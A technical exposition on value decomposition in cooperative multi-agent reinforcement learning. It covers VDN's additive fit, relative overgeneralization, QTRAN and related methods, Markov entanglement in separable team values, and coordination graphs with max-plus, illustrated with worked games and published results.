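Son and colleagues stress that additivity is sufficient for IGM but far stricter than necessary. If a situation has a single best joint action and every agent can recognise the situation, one term per agent is always enough to pick that joint action, however strongly the actions interact. Each agent's term can simply be 1 for its part in the joint action and 0 for everything else. VDN can still fail because its terms must also add up to the predicted reward, and training fits them to make that prediction as accurate as possible.

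### What each term averages

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out exactly which terms this produces. They assume that the agents explore independently of each other, that every action has some chance of occurring, and that each agent's observation reveals the state $s$. Under these conditions, one complete round of fitting gives

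$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid s, a_i\,] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid s\,] + w_i(s), \qquad \sum_i w_i(s) = 0.$$

The first part is the average target when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and its teammates act as they do in the data. The second part is a share of the overall average. The last part, $w_i$, can be anything that sums to zero across the team, so it affects neither $Q_{tot}$ nor any agent's choice.

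The formula follows from the functional ANOVA. For independent inputs, the best additive fit is the overall average plus the main effects, where agent $i$'s main effect is $\mathbb{E}[y \mid s,a_i] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid s]$. The $n$ main effects subtract the overall average $n$ times and the constant adds it back once, which leaves $-(n-1)$ times the average to be split equally among the agents' terms. Each VDN term is therefore the agent's main effect, plus an equal share of the average and a part that cancels in the sum over agents.

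In the narrow aisle, if both robots choose by a fair coin flip and $w_i = 0$, A's terms are $4 - 1.875 = 2.125$ for fetching and $3.5 - 1.875 = 1.625$ for waiting, where 1.875 is half the overall average. The difference between them is A's main effect, which changes sign if B fetches often enough. A's term therefore depends on how often B fetches as well as on A's own action.

Wang and colleagues call this an implicit form of counterfactual credit, because it compares an agent's action with what usually happens in its place. The standard counterfactual formula subtracts the whole average, while VDN subtracts only $(n-1)/n$ of it. If every joint action of a three-agent team earned 6, the standard formula would give each agent zero, and VDN would give each 2, so that the terms add up to the reward.

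The formula also shows when the sum does not help. In a one-step game with independent exploration, an agent that learns alone by averaging the team reward for each of its actions learns $\mathbb{E}[y \mid a_i]$. VDN subtracts the same number from each of these averages, so both methods rank the actions identically. VDN has an advantage in other situations, such as when the agents' behaviour is correlated. An agent that learns alone then attributes the effects of its teammates' actions to its own, whereas a joint fit can separate the contributions if the data contain enough variation.

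Agents' actions are often correlated in a replay buffer even if the agents never coordinate their exploration, because the buffer mixes old and new policies. If two agents each choose an action 10% of the time early in training and 90% of the time later, always independently, their choices have a correlation of 0.64 in a buffer with equal numbers of early and late steps. The formula is only approximate when actions are correlated. Wang and colleagues show that a general formula that did not assume independent exploration, or did not assume that observations reveal the state, would also solve a broad class of least-squares problems that have no known closed-form solution.

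### A game in which the sum chooses 0 over 8

Main effects can rank an agent's actions wrongly when the best joint action is risky. Wang and colleagues use a one-step game in which two agents each choose among three actions. The team earns 8 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If both agents choose uniformly at random, an agent's first action averages $(8-12-12)/3 = -5.33$, while each of its other actions averages $(-12+0+0)/3 = -4$. The overall average is −4.44, so the formula gives $-5.33 + 2.22 = -3.11$ for the first action and $-4 + 2.22 = -1.78$ for each of the others.

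The sums are −6.22 if both choose the first action, −4.89 if one does and −3.56 if neither does. The best joint action has the lowest sum, so the team gets 0 instead of 8. A VDN trained on the game learned −6.23, −4.90 and −3.57, and a much larger one learned nearly the same numbers. The fit explains only 1.5% of the variance in the payoffs, although a single term for the pair of actions would represent the game exactly.

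The outcome depends on how often the agents choose the first action. If a partner chooses it with probability $p$, an agent's first action averages $8p - 12(1-p)$ and its other actions average $-12p$. The first action's advantage is therefore $32p - 12$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.375. The table shows the fitted joint values when both agents have the same $p$. In the top and bottom rows, the agents take a random action 5% of the time. Otherwise, they avoid the first action in the top row and choose it in the bottom row.

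| Probability of the first action | Both choose it (true value 8) | One chooses it (true value −12) | Neither does (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | −22.9 | −11.5 | −0.01 |
| 0.333 | −6.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 |
| 0.375 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.967 | 7.96 | −11.0 | −29.9 |

The fit is accurate for whatever the team usually does but can be badly wrong elsewhere. In the top row, each agent's terms put the first action 11.5 below the others, while in the bottom row they put it 18.9 above. A reader who compared the two sets of terms might think they came from different games. Each set also reinforces the team's current behavior, because agents that avoid the first action keep finding that it does badly. Training usually begins with random actions, which puts $p$ at 0.333. The agents then start to avoid the first action, so $p$ falls further and never reaches the threshold.

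This failure is called *relative overgeneralization*, a term for which Son and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Wei and Luke. Castellini and colleagues describe it as underestimating an action because it earns little when teammates do not match it, even though it would earn more with perfect coordination. The underlying difficulty was known before value decomposition. In 1998, Claus and Boutilier showed that agents that learn separately can fail on a two-player game with three actions each, because they cannot tell a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment. Sunehag and colleagues expected training the agents together to ease this problem, but in a one-step game with independent exploration, joint training leaves the ranking of each agent's actions unchanged.

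More agents make the coordinated action harder to discover. Castellini and colleagues tested a game in which six agents earn 6 if all choose the first action, 0 if only some do and 3 if none do. When agents choose uniformly at random, an agent's five partners all choose the first action once in 243 rounds on average. The best additive fit assigns −1.2 to the joint action worth 6 and about 1.0 to those worth 3. The trained VDN also failed to rank the best joint action first.

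Redundancy, like penalties, can lead agents to make wrong choices. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses how redundancy limits value decomposition, using a one-step game in which two agents can each repair a component or do nothing. Suppose a plant with two broken pumps earns 10 if at least one is working, and each repair costs 2. The team's value is 8 with one repair, 6 with two and 0 with none.

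Under uniform play, repairing averages 7 and doing nothing averages 4, so both agents repair if they maximize the sum, and the team earns 6 instead of 8. But if an agent's partner repairs with probability $p$, repairing is worth $8 - 10p$ more than doing nothing. Once both agents nearly always repair, a fit to their recent behaviour gives doing nothing the higher value, so both stop. The next fit gives repairing the higher value, so both start again. Two agents that share weights and see the same thing could keep switching together. If their policies come to differ, so that one repairs and the other does not, the fit gives each agent's current action the higher value, and neither changes.

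### Changing what the sum has to fit

Replacing the sum with a nonlinear function that can only rise with each agent's utility does not solve the 3×3 game. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, QMIX, which uses such a function, learned a value of about −8 for every joint action that includes the first action, the average of the one good outcome and the four bad ones. It learned 0 for the rest, so the team still chose a joint action with a payoff of 0 and missed the good outcome.

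QTRAN, the method of Son and colleagues, does not require the sum of the agents' terms to predict every payoff. A separate network learns the joint value $Q_{jt}$, which need not be additive. The sum, plus a correction $V$ for the situation, must equal $Q_{jt}$ at the joint action the agents would choose and must not fall below it anywhere else. In the 3×3 game, these conditions hold with $V = 0$ if each agent's term is 4 for the first action and 0 for the others. The sum is then 8 when both agents choose the first action, which matches the true value, but 4 when only one does, where the true value is −12. The agents act correctly because their terms no longer have to describe the payoffs. A reader who took the terms as a forecast would wrongly expect a fairly good payoff when only one agent chooses the first action.

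A method that can represent the best joint action may still fail to find it in training. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat training as a sequence of joint actions. The team's current choice affects the next fit, through exploration or through weights in the training objective, and that fit determines the next choice. They call a joint action *stable* if the next fit leads the team to choose it again. The top and bottom rows of the table both describe stable choices for VDN. Tao and colleagues find that QPLEX, a newer method that can represent any joint value compatible with IGM, also has stable points that are not optimal. With Weighted QMIX, which gives less weight to joint actions that seem inferior, they find that the best joint action is not stable in some games.

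Their remedy is to fit in several rounds. After each round, the method replaces every payoff with its improvement over the team's latest choice, or with zero if there is no improvement. In the 3×3 game, a team that has settled on 0 would next face a payoff of 8 for the best joint action and 0 for everything else. This removes the penalties, so even a plain sum fitted under uniform play ranks the best joint action first, with 4.4 against 1.8 and −0.9. However, the agents no longer act on their own histories alone. Their networks need the team's previous choice as an input, and a joint network has to check at each step whether the new choice is better.

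Tao and colleagues tested this on a hunting task with eight agents, in which capturing prey takes at least two agents and one that tries alone is penalized. All methods did well without the penalty. As the penalty grew towards 5, agents trained with the earlier methods learned to avoid capturing altogether and earned about 0, while those trained with the new method kept hunting. Son and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their own version of the task, where QTRAN's advantage over VDN and QMIX grew with the penalty.

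### Values that grow without limit

In tasks with many steps, an error in the fit can also compound, because each round's targets contain the previous round's estimates. Wang and colleagues construct a task with two agents, two actions and two states in which this happens. In the starting state, the team earns 1 if both agents choose the first action and 0 otherwise. The team stays in that state unless both choose the second action, which sends it permanently to a state with no rewards. The best policy is for both agents to always choose the first action, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$.

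Let $V$ be the current estimate of the starting state's value, and suppose the estimate for the dead state has already shrunk to zero. The targets are $1+\gamma V$ if both choose the first action, $\gamma V$ if one does and 0 if neither does. Their mixed difference is $1 - \gamma V$. Under uniform play, the additive fit misses each corner of a two-by-two table by a quarter of the mixed difference, so its value for the best joint action is

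$$1 + \gamma V - \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - \gamma V) = 0.75 + 1.25\,\gamma V.$$

This becomes the new $V$. The correct update, $1 + \gamma V$, converges for any discount factor below 1. The additive version multiplies $V$ by $1.25\gamma$ each round, so it diverges if $\gamma$ is above 4/5, and practical discount factors are usually well above that. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an initial estimate of zero, the estimate passes the true value of 10 in the ninth round and 2,000 by the fiftieth. Wang and colleagues also saw a VDN diverge on this task.

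At $\gamma = 0.7$ the estimate does converge, but to 6 instead of the true 3.33. In both cases the exact fit still ranks the first action above the second, so the agents would act optimally even though their terms greatly overestimated the team's expected return. Neither optimal behaviour nor convergence shows that the sizes of the terms are right.

Data close to the team's current behaviour reduce the problem. If each agent follows the best policy but chooses at random with probability $\epsilon$, the multiplier in this task falls from $1.25\gamma$ to $(1 + \epsilon^2/4)\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the estimate settles at 10.2, close to the true value of 10.

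Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for tasks with a unique best policy. If exploration is rare enough and the team collects new data in every round, training cannot leave a certain region of value estimates around the optimum once it is inside. That region contains at least one solution that produces the best policy. Their sufficient bound on exploration shrinks exponentially with the number of agents, though the two-state task tolerates far more exploration. The guarantee does not cover training that starts outside the region. In the 3×3 game, a team keeps the first action if it already prefers it, but never learns to prefer it from a random start.

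Wang and colleagues used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each agent controls one unit in a battle, to test whether the choice of data matters in larger tasks. They trained VDN in the usual way on nine maps and saved all its experience, between 20,000 and 50,000 battles per map. By the end of training, these teams won between 62% and 99.6% of their test battles. The researchers then trained new agents on the saved data alone. VDN did poorly, while QTRAN and QPLEX learned much better policies.

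A sum of one term per agent can therefore represent a winning policy on these maps, since the original teams had such a policy. The data also contained enough to learn from, since the other methods succeeded. The likely cause of VDN's failure is the way it fits a sum to old and varied data. The experiment cannot distinguish divergence from wrongly ranked actions, and the mixture of old policies in the data violates the assumptions behind the exact formula.

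Tao and colleagues remark that one unit's action at one step has little effect on a StarCraft battle, so methods without interaction terms suit the game. Good results there are therefore weak evidence that a sum of per-agent values can handle strong interactions. Network size does not explain VDN's poor results on saved data. When Wang and colleagues gave VDN about as many parameters as QPLEX, it improved on some easy maps but did not fundamentally improve on the harder ones.

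## When a team's long-run value is exactly a sum

In the games where a sum of agents' terms failed, the interaction was in the team's shared reward. In many systems, however, each agent has its own state and earns its own reward, and the team's reward is the total. A ride-hailing company's income, for example, is the sum of its drivers' fares. Agents can still affect each other over time, because what one driver does may change which orders another driver gets. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (Chen and Peng, 2025) works out when the long-run value of such a team is a sum of one term per agent.

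With two agents, A has state $s_A$, takes action $a_A$ and earns $r_A(s_A,a_A)$, and likewise for B. A fixed joint policy chooses both actions and may look at both states to do so. The question is whether

$$Q(s,a) = Q_A(s_A,a_A) + Q_B(s_B,a_B),$$

where each agent's term comes from that agent's own reward.

### Separable and entangled transitions

The *joint transition matrix* $P$ has a row for every combination of the two agents' states and actions, and each row lists the probabilities of the next combination. It therefore describes the policy as well as the environment. If the agents are independent, $P$ is a product $P_A \otimes P_B$, meaning that the probability of a joint next step is A's probability times B's. Chen and Peng call $P$ *separable* if it is a linear combination of such products,

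$$P = \sum_j x_j\, P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 1,$$

and *entangled* otherwise, by analogy with quantum physics. They prove that the value splits for every choice of $r_A$ and $r_B$ if and only if $P$ is separable.

Separability is sufficient because it keeps A's expected reward independent of B at every step. A's immediate reward doesn't depend on B's state or action. Under a single product, A's matrix averages this reward over A's possible next steps, and B's matrix has no effect because the reward doesn't vary with B. The result depends only on A's current state and action, and so does any weighted sum of such results. This means A's expected reward one step ahead doesn't depend on B either, and the same argument applies to every later step. Adding up the discounted expected rewards gives $Q_A$, and the same reasoning for B gives $Q_B$.

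$P$ is separable exactly when the probabilities of each agent's next state and action depend only on that agent's current state and action. Physicists call the corresponding condition no-signalling. *Simulating all non-signalling correlations via classical or quantum theory with negative probabilities* (2013) proves constructively that joint states without signalling are combinations of product states, if some weights can be negative.

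For the converse, suppose that A's state affects B's next step. If we reward B for the affected outcome, B's expected reward one step ahead depends on A's state. Chen and Peng show that later steps cannot cancel this dependence, because the discounted sum $I + \gamma P + \gamma^2P^2 + \cdots$, rescaled so that its rows add up to 1, is separable only if $P$ is.

### Two drivers and one order

In Chen and Peng's example, a dispatcher gives each order to one of two drivers, A or B, at random. Each driver's action determines the other's, since A takes the order exactly when B does not. But $P$ is an equal mixture of two products, "A takes it, B idles" and "A idles, B takes it", so it is separable and the value is exactly a sum.

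Suppose an order pays 10 if the driver starts in the centre and 6 if the driver starts in the suburbs, and that taking an order moves the driver to the other zone. Idle drivers stay where they are. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a half chance of each order, each driver has these terms:

| Driver's location | Takes the order | Stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 45.1 | 36.9 |
| Suburbs | 42.9 | 35.1 |

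Before the dispatcher chooses, a driver is worth 41 in the centre and 39 in the suburbs. Solving the equations for the two drivers as a pair, without assuming that their values add, gives exactly the sums of these values: 82 with both in the centre, 80 with one in each zone and 78 with both in the suburbs.

Agents can therefore be coupled even when the team's value is exactly a sum. The expected total depends only on each driver's own chances, not on how their outcomes are linked. If the drivers flipped separate coins and there were enough orders for both, their terms in the sum would be the same, but two drivers in the centre would together earn 0, 10 or 20 in a step instead of always 10.

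A team's value can be additive even when its dynamics involve a strong interaction. Chen and Peng give a transition matrix for two agents with states 0 and 1. If both are in state 1, their next states differ; otherwise, their next states match. But each agent's own next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the current states, so the value is a sum of per-agent terms for any local rewards. Writing this matrix as a weighted sum of products of single-agent transition matrices takes a weight of −1/2. The matrix has the same pattern as the PR box, a hypothetical device in physics, which *An Operational Interpretation of Negative Probabilities and No-Signalling Models* (2014) reproduces with negative probabilities that can never be observed.

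### Acting on the terms

The theorem applies to a fixed policy, and improving the policy can destroy the property that made its value easy to read. With one driver in each zone, the terms add up to 80.2 if the driver in the centre takes the order and 79.8 if the other one does. A dispatcher who acts on this will prefer the centre driver and choose at random only when both drivers are in the same zone. This raises the team values from 82, 80 and 78 to 82.9, 81.1 and 78.9.

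But A's chance of getting an order now depends on where B is, so the new transition matrix is entangled. If each driver learns new terms from its own record of states, actions and earnings, the terms are 46.3 for taking an order in the centre, 47.7 for taking one in the suburbs and 33.0 for idling in the suburbs. No driver idles in the centre after the first step.

| Drivers' locations | True team value | Sum of the drivers' own terms |
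|---|---|---|
| One in each zone | 81.1 | 79.3 |
| Both in the suburbs | 78.9 | 80.7 |

The sums rank the two situations in the wrong order. When both drivers are in the suburbs and A takes the order, A moves to the centre and is certain to get the next order, and A's term includes that gain. B is certain to miss the next order, but B's term for idling doesn't fully reflect the loss, because it also averages over steps in which A was in the centre and B had an even chance of the next order.

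### How far off the sum can be

Chen and Peng measure entanglement by how badly an agent's own state and action predict its next step. For each agent, take the best such prediction and compare it with the true probabilities, given the whole team's situation. The gap is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If this gap is at most $E$ for both agents in every situation, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ now stand for the largest rewards, the sum of the agents' own terms differs from the true value by at most

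$$\frac{4\gamma E\,(r_A + r_B)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $E = 0.01$ and rewards of at most 1 each, the bound is $4 \times 0.9 \times 0.01 \times 2 / 0.01 = 7.2$. The largest possible team value is $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. So even if each agent's next step is predictable to within one percentage point, the bound allows an error of up to 36% of that maximum.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because a wrong prediction can occur at every step, and each one can distort the estimate of all later rewards. As a share of the largest possible value, the bound is $4\gamma E/(1-\gamma)$. With $E = 0.01$, that is 4% at a discount factor of 0.5 and 396% at 0.99, where the bound no longer rules anything out. To guarantee an error below 10% at 0.99, $E$ would have to be below about 0.00025. Agents that look nearly independent from one step to the next can therefore have a long-run value far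 from a sum.

More data does not remove this error, as with any additive fit to a function that is not a sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about a related simplification, leaving weak dependencies between parts of a system out of the model.

The bound can also be very pessimistic. Although low entanglement guarantees a small error, high entanglement doesn't imply a large one. Chen and Peng note that a highly entangled system has no error if every reward is zero.

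### Estimating entanglement from data

Companies already use such sums on a large scale, and Chen and Peng cite order dispatch at the ride-hailing companies DiDi and Lyft. The usual check is whether the resulting policy performs well, but good performance shows little about whether the values are accurate. The check can also be expensive. Lyft's live experiment, for example, needed a complicated design that split the test by time.

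Entanglement takes less work to estimate. A version of the bound averages both the error and the gap over the situations the team actually meets. If each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, any entanglement has to come from the policy, and a recorded run of $T$ steps gives an approximate upper limit on A's average gap:

$$\min_{\pi'} \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a_A} \left|\,\pi(a_A \mid s_t) - \pi'(a_A \mid s_{A,t})\right|.$$

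Here $\pi$ gives A's true action probabilities in the team's state $s_t$, and $\pi'$ is the best approximation that uses only A's own state $s_{A,t}$. The minimisation is convex and splits into a separate small problem for each of A's states. It doesn't require learning any values first.

For the random dispatcher the estimate is zero, because A's chance is always one half. Under the rule that prefers the centre, the drivers spend half their time with one in each zone and half with both in the suburbs. When A is in the suburbs, its chance of an order is one half if B is there too and zero if B is in the centre. The best single guess is one half, which is wrong by one half in a quarter of all steps, so the estimate is 0.125. The bound is then 900 for a team worth about 80, although the sums in the table are off by only 1.7. An estimate of zero would have shown that the sum is usable, but the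 dispatcher can't tell from 0.125 whether it is.

### Large teams under an index policy

The most useful guarantee is for large teams that share a limited resource. Suppose a company has $N$ machines but can service only a fixed share of them at each step. An *index policy* assigns a priority number to each machine state and services the machines with the highest numbers. This couples the machines, since each one is serviced only if few enough others have higher priority.

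Chen and Peng prove that, under technical conditions, the total error of the sum nevertheless grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$ for such policies. As $N$ grows, the proportion of machines in each state varies less and approaches a fixed point. The priority needed to get serviced then hardly changes from step to step, so each machine's own state almost determines whether it gets serviced. The proportions deviate from the fixed point by order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and each machine's entanglement is of the same order. Adding the errors of $N$ machines gives a total error of order $\sqrt{N}$. If the team's value grows in proportion to $N$, quadrupling the number of machines halves the relative error.

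This is an average over the situations that occur in the long run, so it gives little assurance about rare ones, such as a day when half the machines break down together.

Chen and Peng tested the result on a standard benchmark in which each agent has four states. Their largest team, with 1,800 agents, has $4^{1800}$ possible states, more than $10^{1000}$. For each team of $N$ agents, they ran an index policy for $5N$ steps (9,000 for the largest team) and used the recorded data to estimate entanglement and learn each agent's terms. The estimated entanglement per agent fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the total error grew roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, as predicted. The relative error was at most 3%.

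The discount factor in these experiments was 0.5, so a reward five steps away counted for 3% of an immediate one. At 0.9 it would count for 59%, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the bound would be 100 instead of 4. The experiments support the predicted effect of team size but hardly test long horizons, where the bound is weakest.

### Terms trained together

The "only if" half of the theorem assumes that each agent's term comes from its own reward. Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition network trains all the terms together on the team's total reward, so A's term can include A's effect on B's reward. Chen and Peng show in an appendix that such terms can add up exactly to the team's value even when the transitions are entangled.

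A simple case has two agents, A and B, each in state 0 or 1. A's state never changes and A earns nothing. At each step, B either keeps its own state or copies A's, with equal probability, and B earns 1 whenever its state is 1. The transitions are entangled because B's next state depends on A's. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the team's value is still exactly a sum of one term per agent, about 8.2 if A is in state 1 plus about 1.8 if B is. Jointly trained terms can represent this sum, with the larger weight on A's state even though A earns nothing. If A's term came from A's own reward, it would be zero, and B's term alone could not represent the value.

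For the two drivers, too, terms fitted jointly can match the team's value exactly in every situation produced by the rule that prefers the centre, including the first step if both drivers start in the centre. Each term would then no longer estimate what that driver will earn. A dispatcher who only wanted the team's value could still use the joint terms, but forecasting each driver's income would require the drivers' own terms, which are accurate only if the entanglement is small.

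Separable transitions don't make the team's value a sum if the reward itself contains an interaction. In the narrow aisle, two robots that both fetch block each other immediately, so the value is not a sum even if nothing afterwards depends on their choices.

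## Pair terms over actions: coordination graphs

In the narrow aisle, the effect of A's fetching depends on what B does, and no sum with one term per robot can express that. A GA²M handles such cases for ordinary inputs by adding terms for selected pairs, and a *coordination graph* does the same for the actions of a team. The graph has a node for each agent and an edge for each pair of agents that has its own term. In a given situation, the joint value is

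$$Q(a) = \sum_i f_i(a_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} f_{ij}(a_i, a_j),$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. Each $f_{ij}$ is a table with a row for every action of agent $i$ and a column for every action of agent $j$. Without edges, the formula reduces to VDN's plain sum. Guestrin, Koller and Parr introduced coordination graphs in 2001 in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, and also allowed terms for larger groups.

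With two agents, a single pair table can represent any game exactly because it has an entry for every joint action. The table for the narrow aisle contains 2, 6, 4 and 3, and the table for the 3×3 game contains its nine payoffs. Training can fit each entry separately, so the entries don't depend on how often the agents try each joint action, as long as they try all of them. In larger teams, the graph may leave out an interaction. The remaining tables then absorb some of it, and their entries again depend on how often the agents try each joint action.

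The pair tables are ambiguous in the same way as GA²M's heat maps. Training can put the average benefit of A's fetching either in A's own term or in the table for A and B, so a reader should purify the tables before comparing them.

### Choosing a joint action

With pair terms, an agent can no longer find its best action from its own scores. Guestrin and colleagues used an exact method called *variable elimination*. It takes one agent, works out its best reply to every combination of its neighbours' actions, and replaces the agent with a table of the values of these replies. This repeats until one agent is left, which picks its best action, and the others then look up their replies in reverse order. But each new table covers all the neighbours of the agent it replaces, so if every pair has an edge, the first table already covers the rest of the team.

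*Max-plus* avoids these large tables by passing messages along the edges. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, define the message from agent $i$ to agent $j$ as

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i}\Big\{ f_i(a_i) + f_{ij}(a_i,a_j) + \sum_{k \neq j} \mu_{ki}(a_i) \Big\},$$

where $k$ runs over the other neighbours of $i$. The message has one number for each action of agent $j$. On a graph without cycles, that number is the most that agent $i$ and everyone behind it can contribute if $j$ takes that action.

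Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, use a game with three agents in a line. The team earns 2 if all choose action 0 and 1.2 if all choose action 1. Suppose each neighbouring pair contributes half of these amounts when its actions match and nothing when they differ. Max-plus then works as follows:

1. Agent 1 sends agent 2 the numbers 1 and 0.6, the most their shared table can yield if agent 2 chooses action 0 or action 1. Agent 3 sends the same numbers.
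2. Agent 2 adds the messages, which gives 2 for action 0 and 1.2 for action 1.
3. Agent 2 sends agent 1 the best total for each of agent 1's actions, using agent 3's message but not agent 1's own. For action 0, this is the larger of 1 + 1 and 0 + 0.6, which is 2. For action 1, it is the larger of 0 + 1 and 0.6 + 0.6, which is 1.2. Agent 3 receives the same numbers.
4. Each agent takes the action with its highest total. All three choose action 0, and the team earns 2.

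If the agents instead started from action 1 and could change only one at a time, they would stay there, because any single change lowers the reward from 1.2 to 0.6 or 0.

If the entry for "both choose action 1" in the table of agents 2 and 3 rises from 0.6 to 1.5, the best joint action is for everyone to choose action 1, which earns 2.1. Agent 1 switches too, even though its only table is unchanged and still has its highest entry at action 0. To predict one agent's action, a reader may therefore need tables that do not include that agent.

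On graphs without cycles, max-plus finds the exact answer after a finite number of messages. It has no such guarantee on graphs with cycles, because an agent's message can travel around a cycle and return as if it were new information. Kok and Vlassis subtract the average from each message to stop the numbers from growing, and keep the best joint action found so far. They tested variable elimination and max-plus on random graphs of 15 agents with five actions each, or about 30 billion joint actions. When agents had about five neighbours on average, variable elimination took 23.8 seconds and max-plus took 10 milliseconds. Max-plus found nearly optimal joint actions when it kept the best one found so far.

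### Six one-shot games

Castellini and colleagues compared coordination graphs on six games, including the climb game, in which a plain sum ranked the best joint action too low. They published the comparison in 2019 and extended it in *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021). Each game has six agents and lasts one step. The graphs had one term per agent, random groups of two or three agents, or a term for every pair (15 terms) or triple (20). They trained each version on 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random and repeated this ten times.

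Four games are new here. In the dispersion game, agents choose between two actions and earn a reward equal to the size of the smaller group. In the Platonia dilemma, the team earns 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram and 0 otherwise. In the penalty game, the team earns 6 if all choose the first action or all choose the third, and 3 if all choose the second. If some choose the first and others the third, the team loses 6, or gets 0 if anyone chooses the second. In Aloha, each of six islands may transmit by radio, which adds 2 to the reward if its neighbours are silent and subtracts 1 if any of them also transmits.

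The table gives results from Castellini and colleagues (2019) for terms that they trained together to predict the team's reward. Each cell lists the numbers for one term per agent, all pairs and all triples, in that order. The last column is the reward the team loses by taking the joint action that the fit ranks highest.

| Game | Joint actions | Mean squared error | Joint actions ranked correctly | Reward lost |
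|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 64 | 0.62 / 0.09 / 0.09 | 21 / 64 / 64 | 1.7 / 0 / 0 |
| Platonia | 64 | 2.22 / 1.69 / 1.69 | 62 / 62 / 62 | 6 / 6 / 6 |
| Climb | 729 | 0.58 / 0.25 / 0.17 | 726 / 729 / 726 | 3 / 0 / 3 |
| Penalty | 729 | 2.18 / 1.29 / 0.54 | 722 / 722 / 724 | 3 / 6 / 3 |
| Aloha | 64 | 4.78 / 0.91 / 0.07 | 27 / 42 / 64 | 6 / 0 / 0 |

In the dispersion game, the reward stays the same if every agent switches to its other action, so neither action is better on average and the best one-agent terms give both actions the same value. Their error of 0.62 is therefore the entire variance of the reward. Adding pair terms is enough to rank every joint action correctly. In the sixth game, each firefighter can reach two of seven houses and only has to coordinate with those who can reach the same ones. Pair terms reproduced all 8,192 values of this game almost exactly.

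Every graph failed on the Platonia dilemma. The best least-squares fit with pair terms assigns 5.6 to the case where nobody sends a telegram, whose true payoff is 0, and 3.0 to each case with one sender, whose true payoff is 6. Pair terms could rank these cases correctly. For example, if each sender adds 1 and each pair of senders subtracts 2, the total is 0 with no sender, 1 with one, 0 with two and negative with more. But fitting the terms to the average payoff gives them the wrong values. VDN had the same problem in the 3×3 game.

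Terms that cover more agents can make the choice of joint action worse, as in the climb game. The exact pair fit correctly ranks the best joint action, at 3.2, above the safe ones, at 2.1. Adding triple terms lowers the average error but also lowers the best joint action's value to −0.7. That joint action accounts for only one in 729 samples, so a large error there adds little to the average. In the penalty game, adding pairs cut the error by 41% but doubled the lost reward. A lower average error therefore does not guarantee that a graph's tables will lead to good decisions.

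A single network with a separate output for each of the 729 joint actions can represent the climb game exactly, but after the same amount of training it lost 2.7 on average because it had to learn the value of every joint action separately.

### Hunting in pairs

These games have one situation and one step. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) extended pair terms to longer tasks by using one neural network to produce the tables for all pairs. The network takes the histories of the two agents in a pair as input, so what it learns from one pair carries over to the others.

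In the test task, eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10×10 grid. Each agent sees the 5×5 area around it. Two neighbouring agents that try to catch a prey at the same time earn the team 10, and an agent that tries alone incurs a penalty. A successful capture removes both hunters from the grid, so the team can earn at most 40.

Without a penalty, VDN did as well as a graph with all 28 pairs. As the penalty grew, VDN became unreliable, and at 1.5 or more it failed completely. At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and agents that learned separately ended with a return of 0, while the full graph reached a nearly optimal return in all its runs. QTRAN also learned the task, but more slowly. A graph with a separate network for each pair also had the necessary pair terms, but it learned very slowly because pairs could not share experience.

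The choice of edges affected what the agents learned. When Böhmer and colleagues connected the agents in a line, a ring or a star, some runs found nearly optimal policies and others earned nothing. They suggest that the early captures in the failed runs happened to involve agents without a shared table, so the remaining tables could not record the success, and the agents stopped trying to catch prey before the connected pairs had learned the value of doing so.

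In another version, one agent could catch prey alone, but a coin flip at each step determined whether a capture gave a reward of 1 or −1. Only an agent near a certain corner could see the result. The full graph did much better than VDN, QMIX and QTRAN because one agent could watch the corner and share what it saw while the others hunted. A graph's better score therefore does not by itself show that the team's reward contains an interaction.

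On six StarCraft II maps, adding pair terms improved results only slightly over VDN. Böhmer and colleagues concluded that the benchmark probably does not suffer from relative overgeneralization. Full tables were also hard to learn there, since 13 actions per agent give 169 entries per pair. They replaced each entry with a product of two numbers, one for each agent's action, which reduced the network's outputs for each pair from 169 to 26.

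### How many tables a reader faces

A team of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and if each agent has $m$ actions, each pair table has $m^2$ entries. The table gives the counts for ten agents with ten actions each.

| Terms | Number of tables | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| One per agent | 10 | 100 |
| All pairs | 45 | 4,500 |
| All triples | 120 | 120,000 |
| The whole team | 1 | 10,000,000,000 |

These counts are for a single situation, and sharing one network doesn't reduce them, though it does reduce the number of parameters to learn. The network produces new entries whenever the agents' histories change, so a 200-step episode can have up to 900,000 pair entries to read.

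A graph with few edges is much easier to read. Ten agents in a line have nine pair tables with 900 entries in total. But omitting an edge means assuming that those two agents do not interact, and the tables provide no way to test that assumption.

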